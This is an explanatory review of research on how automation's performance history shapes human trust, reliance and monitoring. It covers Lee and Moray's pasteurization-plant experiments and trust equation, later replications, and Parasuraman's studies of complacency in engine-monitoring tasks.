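# How performance history shapes trust in automation

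## What trust in automation means and how it is measured

An operator supervises an automatic controller that has kept a liquid at the right temperature for three weeks without a mistake. The operator can keep checking its readings every few minutes, or do other work and come back only when an alarm sounds. A batch spoils if the controller fails while nobody is looking, but the checks waste time if it never fails.

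Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, have run experiments since the late 1980s to learn how a system's record of success and failure affects people's trust in it and their behavior. They use *automation* to mean any technology that takes over sensing, deciding or acting that a person would otherwise do, such as an autopilot or a program that writes code.

### Trust, reliance and related terms

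Researchers have never agreed on a single definition of trust, but many use the one from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew on research on trust both between people and in machines. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

*Reliance* is the act of leaving the system in control or accepting its advice, whatever the person says they feel. Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a chain borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about the system inform an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Other factors can intervene at every link. Suppose an operator trusts the controller but runs a short job by hand because setting up the controller would take longer than the job.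 A week later, the same operator has begun to doubt the controller but leaves it on because a pump is leaking elsewhere in the plant. A researcher who recorded only whether the controller was on would misjudge the operator's trust both times.

People's stated trust and their behaviour can also differ with AI advice. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study of moral advice in which participants said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements to about the same extent in response to both.

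*Reliability* is the share of tasks or trials on which the system performs correctly. An experimenter can set it in advance, but an operator can only infer it from the system's record, and a record without failures is consistent with a range of reliabilities. Suppose the controller has handled 300 batches without a failure, and that failures are independent. A controller that fails on average once in 100 batches would produce such a run only about 5% of the time, so the operator can largely rule out that failure rate. But the operator can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000, which would produce such a run about 74% of the time.

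*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds capability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust. They use "resolution" for how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability. An operator who trusts a controller that is right 70% of the time about as much as one that is right 99% of the time has poor resolution. Timing also matters, because an operator who goes by the long-run average may judge the controller accurately for the month as a whole but misjudge it on the afternoon when a sensor drifts.

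Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the usual names for the two ways reliance goes wrong. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, so that people monitor it poorly or let it bias their decisions. Complacency, which means checking a system less than its actual failure risk warrants, is a form of misuse. *Disuse* is relying on automation too little, which they traced most often to false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers, and the mills lost part of the controllers' benefit.

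Studies of AI advice apply the same distinction to single decisions. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance this way. They point out that a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of good judgement, since someone who accepts everything a 95%-accurate system proposes will get a high score despite accepting all of its errors.

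*Self-confidence* is the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task by hand. It matters because the alternative to using the system is often doing the task oneself. Researchers therefore sometimes subtract the self-confidence rating from the trust rating. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) used this measure with people who matched photographs of faces with advice from a simulated recognition system that was right 95% of the time. The higher a participant's trust was relative to their self-confidence, the more the advice improved their accuracy. The correlation was .32, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Even the participants who trusted the system were less accurate than the system would have been alone.

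*Authority* is what a system may do without a person approving each step. The controller might have authority to adjust the heater within set limits but not to shut down the line. Reliance can change from minute to minute, and two operators can rely very differently on a controller with the same authority. Authority usually changes because someone decides to change it, and that person may not be the operator. Parasuraman and Riley called such a decision *abuse* when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with it.

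### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trust. *Performance* is what the system does, including how reliably and predictably it does it. *Process* is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether it is now doing the job they intended. For the operator in the control room, performance is three weeks of correct temperatures. Process might be the knowledge that the controller compares two sensors and closes a valve if they disagree. Purpose would include the manufacturer having designed it for milk, which matters if the plant switches to a thicker product.

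A track record is mainly evidence about performance, but Lee and See note that an observer may also infer the mechanism from the behaviour, and the designer's intentions from the mechanism. Those inferences can be wrong even if nothing in the record shows it. For example, a controller that had processed milk for three weeks would have the same record whether or not it could handle a different product on Monday.

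Lee and See also argue that trust based only on reliable performance is more fragile than trust based on an understanding of the other party's motives. This idea is plausible, but the study they cite for it concerned close relationships between people, and it is unclear whether the idea also applies to a temperature controller.

One experiment allows a rough comparison of how performance and process affect trust. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), participants received advice of high or low reliability through either a more transparent or a less transparent interface. Trust averaged 3.14 with the reliable advice and 2.30 with the unreliable advice, a gap of more than one standard deviation. Greater transparency made correct decisions about a quarter faster, so participants evidently used the extra information, but it did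 not change their trust. Everett and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed on whether people trust interpretable AI more.

The field's focus on performance also partly reflects the kinds of machines researchers studied. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, observe that researchers developed these ideas mostly for systems with bounded tasks and outputs that are fairly easy to measure. For chatbots and other social systems, some psychologists now separate performance trust from moral trust, the belief that a system is sincere and ethical. Everett and colleagues note that a system can be highly capable but deceptive. A long run of correct answers would not show that a system is sincere and ethical, although people may well treat it as if it did.

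### Ratings, choices and monitoring

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) cites a literature review that found more than 30 measures of trust. The measures relevant to performance history fall into three kinds.

The first way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust the system. The most cited questionnaire, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has twelve items such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". Many experiments use only a single rating from 0 to 100. Questionnaires are cheap and easy to adapt, but *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering the components of a validated scale can easily undermine it.

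Another approach is to record whether people choose manual or automatic control. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a report from a US Army laboratory, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) logged how often aviators switched automation on unprompted, how often they did so when the system suggested it, and how much of the time it stayed on. With a decision aid, the equivalent measure is whether the person accepts the advice.

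Researchers can also measure monitoring, usually with an eye tracker. They count how often and for how long a person looks at the automated task, or at the raw data behind it, and generally interpret more looking as less trust. For the operator in the control room, this may be the most informative measure, because the operator leaves the controller on whether trust is high or low and changes only how much they check it.

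When researchers measure trust matters as much as how they measure it. Suppose two operators each rate their trust in the controller at 70 out of 100 at the end of a session. One operator's trust stayed at 70 throughout, while the other's rose to 90, fell to 40 after a failure and recovered to 70. A single questionnaire at the end cannot distinguish the two, so it misses the effect of the failure. Ratings after each trial or block of trials capture that effect. They can also show that trust did not change when it should have. In both *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024) and *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants rated their trust block by block while the experimenters changed the system's reliability, and the ratings did not follow the changes.

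The three kinds of measure agree only weakly. Patton collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and their use of automation or agreement with it. The weighted average was .15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, the highest coming from a study with six participants. Trust was more closely related to monitoring, with an average correlation of −.31, meaning that people who trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less. However, that average combines only three correlations from two experiments, one with 35 participants and the other with six. But in another study, where participants had to take a deliberate step to see additional information, those with more trust checked more.

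In the Army study, seventeen military aviators flew a simulated multitasking exercise with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Here too, their trust scores did not predict how much they used the automation. The situation did predict use, with aviators delegating more in fast-changing subtasks such as tracking and accepting the system's prompts more often under high mental workload. A sample of seventeen is too small to rule out a modest link between trust and use, but the study would probably have detected a strong one.

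Trust may still influence behaviour even if these correlations are low, because they compare people with one another. Every operator could use the system more as their own trust rose, and the correlations could still be low if operators differed in how much trust they needed before using it. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) looked separately at experiments that manipulated reliability and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised actual use. Ratings and behaviour therefore both respond to performance, but anyone who forecasts behaviour from ratings alone is likely to expect too large a change.

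### How much performance matters

Several groups have pooled studies of what influences trust, a method called meta-analysis. The most recent, *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covers AI assistants and was undertaken because earlier research had reached inconsistent conclusions about which factors matter and how strongly. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), by the psychologist Peter Hancock and colleagues, covers robots. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reproduces its main results, including a correlation of .60 between robot performance and trust, with a confidence interval from .54 to .65. The next highest correlations in that summary were .27 for both the operator's ability and the characteristics of the team, followed by .22 for a general propensity to trust and .17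 for the nature of the task. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in trust that the factor accounts for on its own, which is 36% for performance and about 7% for ability.

The 2021 analysis updated *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011). In both analyses, robot performance correlated more strongly with trust than human or environmental factors did. The 2011 correlations were .34 for performance, .09 for human factors and .11 for the environment, and the last two could not be distinguished from zero. The 2011 analysis had only ten papers with usable correlations, so the rise from .34 to .60 for performance probably reflects the amount of data more than any change in people.

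How much performance affects trust depends on the kind of system. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, pooled 65 articles and found that reliability predicted trust in AI, but so did human-likeness and other features that have no bearing on how well a system works. Everett and colleagues report from the same meta-analysis that performance mattered relatively more for plain algorithms and automated vehicles than for robots and chatbots.

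A correlation of .60 is large for psychology, and it is good evidence that people who deal with a better system generally trust it more. It is much weaker evidence about how trust changes over time. Hancock and colleagues remarked in 2011 that existing work had mostly looked at trust at a single moment and not at how it develops. Fifteen years later, Everett and colleagues still describe much of the research they cite as cross-sectional, meaning that it measures people at only one point in time. Such research cannot show how many successes it takes to build trust in a new controller, or how far one failure sets it back.

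## How trust rose, fell and returned in a simulated pasteurization plant

To follow trust over time, researchers need operators to rate the same machine repeatedly, and the machine must fail at planned times. The psychologist Neville Moray ran such experiments with his colleagues Bonnie Muir and John Lee, using computer simulations of a pasteurization plant. Muir and Moray ran theirs first but did not publish them until 1996, four years after Lee and Moray's first paper.

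### The plant and the operator's job

*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) uses and describes a rebuilt version of Muir and Moray's plant. Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it to a heater. A three-way valve then sorts the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the main vat to be heated again.

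The operator adjusts the steam that heats the milk and runs the pump in either manual or automatic mode. In manual mode the operator types in each new pump rate, while in automatic mode a controller matches the pump rate to the flow of incoming milk. The operator tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible without emptying the main vat, which would shut the plant down.

Lee and Moray's version had two pumps and a heater, and operators could run each by hand or automatically. The plant pasteurized orange juice, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023). The experiment depended on operators always having an alternative to the automation, and on bad choices soon showing up in the plant's output.

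### Sixty trials with faults

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) summarize Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Each participant completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after every trial. Lee and Moray introduced pump faults at trials 26 and 40. A faulty pump still ran but did not deliver the flow the operator or controller had set. Trust rose mildly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after trials 26 and 40.

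The experiment included transient faults, which soon cleared, and continuous faults, which persisted. John Lee's dissertation from this work, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports that both kinds affected trust over several trials. According to Jieun Lee's account of the experiment, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then began to recover even if the fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level.

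Trust in a pump could rise while the pump was still faulty. One plausible reason is that operators can learn to work around a persistent fault. If a pump always delivers too much, the operator can set a lower rate or take over by hand, and the plant's output recovers.

### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray first analyzed the ratings with ordinary regression, which showed that trust depended on whether there was a fault and on how well the plant performed. Because that analysis treated each trial separately, it could not describe how trust carries over from one trial to the next. They therefore built a time-series model, an equation that predicts each value in a sequence partly from the values before it.

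Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the fitted equation. With the numbers rounded, it is:

trust now = 0.57 × trust before + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance before − 0.74 × fault now + 0.30 × fault before

"Now" is the current trial and "before" is the previous one. Trust is rated from 1 to 10. Performance runs from 0 to 100 and reflects the share of the plant's input that came out properly pasteurized. The fault term is 0 if the pump works. Otherwise it is a code from 1 to 4, for faults that averaged 15%, 20%, 30% or 35% of the requested flow.

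The first term means that 57% of the previous trial's trust carries over. The last term adds to trust if there was a fault on the previous trial. That fault has already lowered the previous trust rating, and 57% of the lowered rating carries over, so the last term cancels part of the loss that carries over with it.

The equation also separates a fault's own effect on trust from the effect of the output lost to it. The smallest fault immediately lowers trust by 0.74 points, even if the operator compensates so well that output does not change. A fall in output of about 12 points on the 100-point scale would lower trust by the same amount.

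An invented example shows what the equation implies. Suppose performance has held steady at 80 without faults for long enough that trust has settled at 9.1. A fault of the largest size then halves performance to 40 for one trial. Performance returns to 80 on the next trial, either because the fault has cleared or because the operator has found a way to restore output while the fault continues.

| Trial | Trust if the fault clears | Trust if the fault continues |
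|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Fault begins | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| One trial later | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Two trials later | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Three trials later | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| Five trials later | 9.0 | 5.0 |

These values are calculated from the equation, not taken from people's ratings. They follow the pattern that Lee and Jieun Lee describe, in which effects last for several trials and trust partly recovers while a fault continues. In the right-hand column, trust recovers only because output does. If the same fault had never reduced output, trust calculated from the equation would fall by 3.0 points on the first trial and then keep declining gradually.

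In the left-hand column, trust regains about three-quarters of its loss on the first good trial. This is a little surprising, because people often describe trust as quick to lose and slow to rebuild. The loss is still much larger than any single gain before it, since trust was already near its ceiling. But in this equation, a fault that has ended has no lasting effect on trust.

### What the equation leaves out

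Lee and Moray tested whether including trials further back improved the predictions. Raeth and Reising explain that adding the trial before last, or the one before that, contributed only noise. Older events still affect operators' trust because some of it carries over from each trial to the next. Their influence shrinks by 43% with every trial, so only about 6% of a difference in trust remains after five trials.

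The length of a good record therefore hardly matters. Suppose a new operator starts with trust of 5 and the plant performs at 80 without faults. Trust reaches 6.8 after one trial and is within 0.02 points of its ceiling of 9.1 after ten. Another 500 perfect trials would not raise it measurably, and a fault on trial 511 would reduce trust as much as an identical fault on trial 11.

Sixty trials are too few to show whether real operators behave this way after hundreds of good ones. Lee told Raeth and Reising that the model's time steps were six minutes long, so the whole record covered about six hours of operation. The participants were also inexperienced, and an operator with years in the same control room may well remember more than the last few trials. Raeth and Reising suspected that experienced pilots do. When they adapted the equation for combat aircraft, they replaced the single previous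 trial with a weighted average over a longer history, but they did so on theoretical grounds, without new data.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues raise two other limits. The model does not explain why trust should be a simple weighted sum of these quantities, and it is hard to apply to tasks where performance or faults are hard to measure. A pump's flow is easy to compare with the flow requested, but there is no equally simple measure of how wrong a piece of advice is. Researchers have since tried other models, including one in which trust at each moment follows a Beta distribution.

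### Trust compared with self-confidence

The equation predicts how much trust operators report, but not whether they choose manual or automatic control. In the 1992 experiment, Lee and Moray noticed that trust alone did not explain these choices, and they proposed that self-confidence also played a part. They tested this idea in their 1994 paper and found that operators tended to use the automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in running the plant by hand, and to take over when their confidence was greater.

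Suppose an operator rates their trust in the pump controller at 7 and their confidence in running the pump by hand at 5. Because trust is higher, the operator leaves the controller on. A fault then lowers trust to 4, below self-confidence, and the operator switches to manual. But running the pump by hand is harder than the operator expected, and the main vat nearly empties twice. The operator's self-confidence drops to 3, below trust, so the operator turns the controller back on.

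The operator's trust did not recover between the second decision and the third. The operator switched the automation back on only because manual control had become less attractive. Someone watching the controls would see automation switched off after a failure and on again soon afterwards, and might wrongly conclude that trust had returned. A more skilled operator, with self-confidence of 8 and the same trust in the controller, would have run the pump by hand from the beginning.

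Raeth and Reising give the general form of the full 1994 model, which is less clear-cut than this example. The share of control that an operator leaves to the automation depends on the gap between trust and self-confidence, the share they left to it last time, a personal bias for or against automation, and chance. Because the previous share matters, operators tend to continue with whatever they are already doing, so someone whose trust slightly exceeds their self-confidence may stay in manual mode for a while.

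Lee's dissertation reports that the time-series model, with the individual biases, explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the plant's three controllers. A further experiment showed that the model still described operators' choices under different fault conditions, and that the biases matched their general attitudes to automation.

These figures conflict less than they seem to with the average correlation of .15 between trust and use that Patton found across studies. Patton's correlations mostly compare people with one another, while Lee's model follows each operator over time and includes a term for that operator's bias, which accounts for many of the differences between people. The model also includes self-confidence and previous use, and previous use alone can predict a lot if people rarely change modes. Trust therefore accounts for only part of the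 60.9% to 86.5%.

Parasuraman and Riley drew a more cautious lesson from the research of this period. They thought it was difficult to predict when people would use automation, because individuals differ greatly and because trust, workload and risk affect each other. The 1994 model does not really contradict them. It works well once a researcher has measured an operator's biases, but those measurements aren't available for a new operator.

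Victor Riley, who ran experiments with pilots and other operators, suggested to Raeth and Reising that people who can do a task by hand will turn automation off quickly when it fails and turn it back on more slowly when it recovers. Raeth and Reising say his data support this. A model that only compares trust with self-confidence could produce this pattern only if trust or self-confidence lagged behind the pump's actual condition.

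*The dynamics of trust* compared trust in automation with trust in human partners in equivalent situations, using two simulated process control experiments, to test whether any of these patterns are specific to machines. Trust was related to the allocation of tasks in the same way for both, but the relationship was weaker for human partners. People apparently hesitate more to take work away from a colleague they doubt than from a doubted controller, although the comparison alone does not explain why.

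### Harmless faults and the spread of distrust

*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments in which operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the performance of the plant as a whole.

In the design that Jieun Lee later copied, a fault could be visible yet harmless. The pump delivered the requested flow, always delivered 10% too much, or varied randomly around the target. Its display was accurate, read 10% too high, or varied randomly around the true value. A constant 10% excess in flow is easy to correct for, and a display that reads 10% too high does not affect the milk unless the operator acts on it.

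Some loss of trust after a harmless error seems reasonable, even though the plant works just as well as before. A wrong display on a pump is evidence about how well the pump was built or maintained, and operators can't be sure that the next error will also be harmless. How much trust they should lose depends on how often small errors come before large ones in that kind of equipment, which operators in a simulation had no way to know.

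When operators came to distrust one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another function of that component less. For example, a misleading display could reduce trust in the pump's ability to control the flow. Distrust did not spread to an independent component of the same plant or to other systems. Jieun Lee mentions that the pump manipulations had no significant effect on ratings of the three-way valve, which was one reason for leaving the valve out of the later questionnaire.

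Lee and See call this functional specificity, meaning the degree to which a person's trust attaches to a particular component or function rather than to the whole system. Operators in Muir and Moray's plant drew the boundary roughly where an engineer might, since a pump's display and its controller plausibly share causes of failure, while a separate valve may not. The boundary was easy to see because the pump and the valve were distinct objects on the screen with distinct jobs. The result is less informative about systems whose parts users cannot see.

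### Whether trust grows with experience

Muir and Moray also found that trust changed very little with experience, with a few exceptions. This seems to conflict with Lee and Moray's finding that participants became more trusting as they used a reliable pump.

Part of the explanation may be when the ratings began. The 1992 record includes the training trials, when participants were still learning what the pumps did. In Jieun Lee's reproduction of Muir and Moray's procedure, participants needed at least eight training sessions and had to score over 80% on four successive runs before starting the main experiment. If most of the growth in trust happens early, as Lee and Moray's equation implies, operators' trust would grow little after this much training.

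Some of the 1992 rise in trust may also have come from operators' own learning rather than from the pumps. In the equation, performance is the joint result of the operator and the automation, and trust rises with output whatever the cause. As operators got better at running the plant, output would have improved, and they may have given the pumps the credit.

Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated Muir and Moray's procedure with the rebuilt plant in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, and Jieun Lee's dissertation describes a replication of the same design in detail. Twelve male students took part, but three let the main vat run empty and crashed the plant, which left nine for the analysis. They rated their trust on a 100-point scale after each of four runs in a session. Average trust rose from 77.5 after the first run to 81.7 after the fourth with a pump that delivered exactly what they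 requested, and from 76.9 to 80.4 with a randomly varying pump.

Trust rose with use, but only by about four points out of 100, which is arguably closer to Muir and Moray's "very little" than to a real increase. Jieun Lee's conventional tests found a significant effect of run for both pumps, but Lee's Bayesian tests favoured no overall effect, by about four to one for the accurate pump and eleven to one for the variable one. The best-supported difference was between the first and fourth runs with the accurate pump.

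Faults also had weaker effects than in the original study. Muir and Moray had found that both control and display errors affected overall trust. In the replication, only the display made a significant difference, with average trust of 83.0 for an accurate display and 74.9 for one that varied randomly. Jieun Lee concludes that trust lost after a fault can return with error-free experience, which agrees with Lee and Moray. However, each fault condition in the pasteurizer lasted a whole session, so the experiment was not a good test of recovery. A driving-simulator experiment in the same dissertation was a better test because drivers rated their trust again after a failure.

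### Faith, dependability and predictability

Muir and Moray's finding about how the basis of trust changes is the one that clearly failed to replicate. Muir had borrowed three ideas from research on close relationships. *Predictability* is whether the machine behaves consistently from moment to moment. *Dependability* is whether the operator can count on the machine to do its job. *Faith* is the belief that the machine will cope with situations the operator has not yet seen.

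Muir expected trust to rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith, as it supposedly does between people getting to know each other. The 1996 results showed the reverse order, with faith best predicting overall trust at the start, followed by dependability and then predictability. This makes some sense, because a new operator has no record to go by and can only hope that the machine will work. The finding became widely cited.

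Lee, Yamani and colleagues found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout, which matched neither order. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two more experiments, the second with engineering students like those in the original. Dependability was again the best predictor at the start, and predictability and faith became important later.

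That is good reason to stop saying that trust in machines begins with faith, but weaker support for saying that it begins with dependability. Jieun Lee's analysis compared three closely related ratings from only nine people. After the first training session, dependability on its own explained 92% of the variation in overall trust, compared with 83% for predictability and 69% for faith. Different answers from one or two participants could have changed the ranking. The questions also overlap, since saying you can count on a pump to do its job is close to saying you trust it.

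The replications also point to a change in how people use automation. Jieun Lee's operators spent 60% to 68% of their time in automatic mode, depending on the condition, which was much more than Muir and Moray's had. She attributes this to people having become more familiar with automation since the 1980s. But these are averages over only nine operators. Three ran the pump only by hand and another three only automatically, so most of the group did not change modes in response to the faults. The correlation between trust and automatic use was .31, whereas Muir and Moray had reported a high correlation.

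### How trust affected monitoring

Operators can change how closely they monitor automation without changing modes. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored the automation less the more they trusted it. In the last of his dissertation's four experiments, Lee examined which information operators used to control the plant and likewise found that they checked untrusted automation more often. Certain sequences of checks were also associated with poor performance.

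Watching a trusted pump less is sensible up to a point, because it leaves time for the heater and the vat. It was also fairly safe in this plant, because a pump fault large enough to matter would soon burn the milk or send it back for another pass, and the operator could notice the fall in output without watching the pump. An operator whose only job is to catch rare failures, and who gets no such sign when one occurs, depends much more on continuing to check.

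## How a steady record weakens checking in an engine-monitoring task

The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues studied whether people with other work to do would keep checking an automatic system whose reliability never changed. Unlike the pasteurization plant, their task gave no later sign of a missed fault. If the automation failed while nobody was looking, the fault cleared after ten seconds.

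### Three tasks on one screen

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments on a simple flight simulation. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe in detail what appears to be the main experiment, which involved 24 adults.

The simulation, the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, shows three tasks in separate windows. In one, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting target centred. In another, they keep two fuel tanks at a set level by pumping fuel from supply tanks with pumps that occasionally stop. The third window has four gauges for engine temperature and pressure. Each pointer normally wavers around the middle of its scale, but a malfunction makes it waver around a different point.

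Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand throughout, while an automatic system monitored the gauges. When the system detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the shifted pointer and press the key for that gauge. If the participant also missed it, the gauge returned to normal ten seconds after the fault began.

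Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. In the constant condition, the monitor detected 14 of them (87.5%) for half the participants and 9 (56%) for the other half throughout. In the alternating condition, the monitor switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, or twelve blocks. The experimenters turned the monitor off for the last two blocks to simulate a complete breakdown.

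### Constant and alternating reliability

In the first block, people whose monitor had constant reliability and people whose monitor had alternating reliability did not differ significantly in how many of its failures they caught. From the second block on, the alternating group caught significantly more. After the fourth block, that group caught more than 80%, while the constant group caught only about a third. When the monitor was off and participants had to detect all sixteen malfunctions themselves, the constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

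Both groups had detected malfunctions at similarly high rates when they did all three tasks by hand, so neither had gained an advantage from practice.

Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether a constant monitor caught 87.5% of malfunctions or only 56%. Parasuraman and colleagues had based their predictions on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and don't revise it if the device always behaves the same way. On this account, complacency depends on how consistent the automation is as well as how good it is. But the experiment divided 24 people among four versions of the automation, so it could easily have missed a difference between the two constant levels.

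The less reliable monitor may also have looked better than it was, because participants missed some of its failures. A participant who caught a third of the failures would have seen the monitor fix nine malfunctions per block and fail about twice, an apparent reliability of about 80%.

In the other experiment, people only had to watch the gauges. Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants then detected nearly all the failures, whether or not the monitor's reliability was constant. Constant reliability therefore did not by itself make them careless. They missed failures when they also had to steer a target and fill tanks.

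### When failures are rare

These results might not apply to real equipment because the monitors failed unrealistically often. Even the better one failed twice every ten minutes, and no airline would install such a device. Operators of real equipment may go months without seeing a failure.

In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), the automation failed only once in a session. About half of the participants who had to steer and manage fuel while monitoring the gauges caught the failure. Participants did better when the gauges were their only task. Those with the other tasks were also more likely to miss a failure late in the session than one near the start, so a steady record still weakened checking when failures were rarer.

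Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested systems whose reliability was closer to that of real equipment. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, report that these systems were 87%, 98% and 99.7% reliable and that participants worked for three sessions of about 100 minutes each. The least reliable system missed about one problem in eight, and the most reliable about one in 330.

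As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more, caught fewer of its failures and took longer to respond to them. The type of display also had a large effect, and participants did worst on displays that took more thought to read. Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people would detect a single failure over the three sessions, and concluded that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring.

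Bailey and Scerbo report that monitoring in this study got worse as people gained experience, but Onnasch and colleagues say that time on the task made no difference. Neither group reports that people got better at catching failures with experience. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, appears to cover the same two experiments and may explain the discrepancy. Bailey ties the decline to highly reliable systems and to the more demanding displays, so an average over all conditions could hide it.

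In *Near-Perfect Automation*, 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, missing one target and raising one false alarm. Only 34% of participants correctly identified the miss, compared with 67% for the false alarm. Trust fell among those who noticed a failure but rose among those who did not, to whom the automation had seemed perfect.

A false alarm is easier to catch because it draws attention, whereas a miss looks the same as normal operation. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) found a similar gap among 96 people using less reliable automation. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, and they overlooked more of both when their workload was high.

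### More failures overlooked, but fewer in total

People may be safer with a more reliable system even if they catch a smaller share of its failures, because there are fewer failures to catch. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey tested this with the same task battery in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*. They assigned 65 engineering students to work without an alarm or with one that caught 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of malfunctions. The alarm only announced a malfunction, so participants still had to find and reset the gauge.

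| Malfunctions the alarm caught | Share of the alarm's misses that people caught | Malfunctions that neither caught |
|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 75% | 7.9% |
| 75% | 71% | 7.4% |
| 87.5% | 58% | 5.3% |
| 93.75% | 51% | 3.0% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes that people dealt with every malfunction the alarm announced. The decline in the middle column was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 13 people per group. Even if the decline is real, it does not cancel the benefit of a better alarm. Onnasch and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon's meta-analysis of 22 studies, which also found that the combined performance of person and automation rose steadily with reliability, although below a reliability of about 70% people did worse than with no automation.

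This is a good reason to install the better alarm, but the combined scores in these experiments treat every malfunction as equally serious. The result is less reassuring if a better system's rare failures are also its worst ones, because the students caught only about half of the malfunctions that the best alarm missed.

### How attention drifts away

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and gave attention the central role. People doing several tasks have to divide their attention among them. Steering and fuel management need constant action, and the effects of neglecting them show immediately. The gauges usually need no action, so people shift their attention from them to the other tasks, and do so more readily when they believe the automation is reliable.

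Suppose a participant who glances at the gauges every ten seconds gets busy with a fuel tank and leaves them for half a minute. When they look again, all four pointers are in the middle. The longer gap seems to have done no harm, so the participant is more willing to leave the gauges for half a minute next time. They would have learned the same lesson if a fault had appeared and cleared while they were looking away. Only noticing a failure can teach them otherwise, and they become less likely to notice one as the gaps grow.

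This loop can occur even if no one decides that the automation is perfect. It also fits the control result, since a person with no other task has nothing else to attend to. Alternating reliability may interrupt the loop, because periods with many failures make the person more likely to catch one and start checking more often.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. This may be because practice with a system that usually works consists mostly of uneventful periods, which weaken checking.

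Parasuraman and Manzey reach a similar conclusion about *automation bias*, the tendency to let a decision aid replace one's own search for information. Someone with this bias may fail to act because the aid raised no alarm, or may follow its advice when it is wrong. They say that the bias affects experts and beginners, individuals and teams, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. That last claim is strong, given that it rests on the training and instructions researchers had tried by 2010. Working conditions can also make a large difference. In the 1993 experiments, people caught most failures when reliability varied and nearly all of them when they had no competing task.

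### Whether checking less is a mistake

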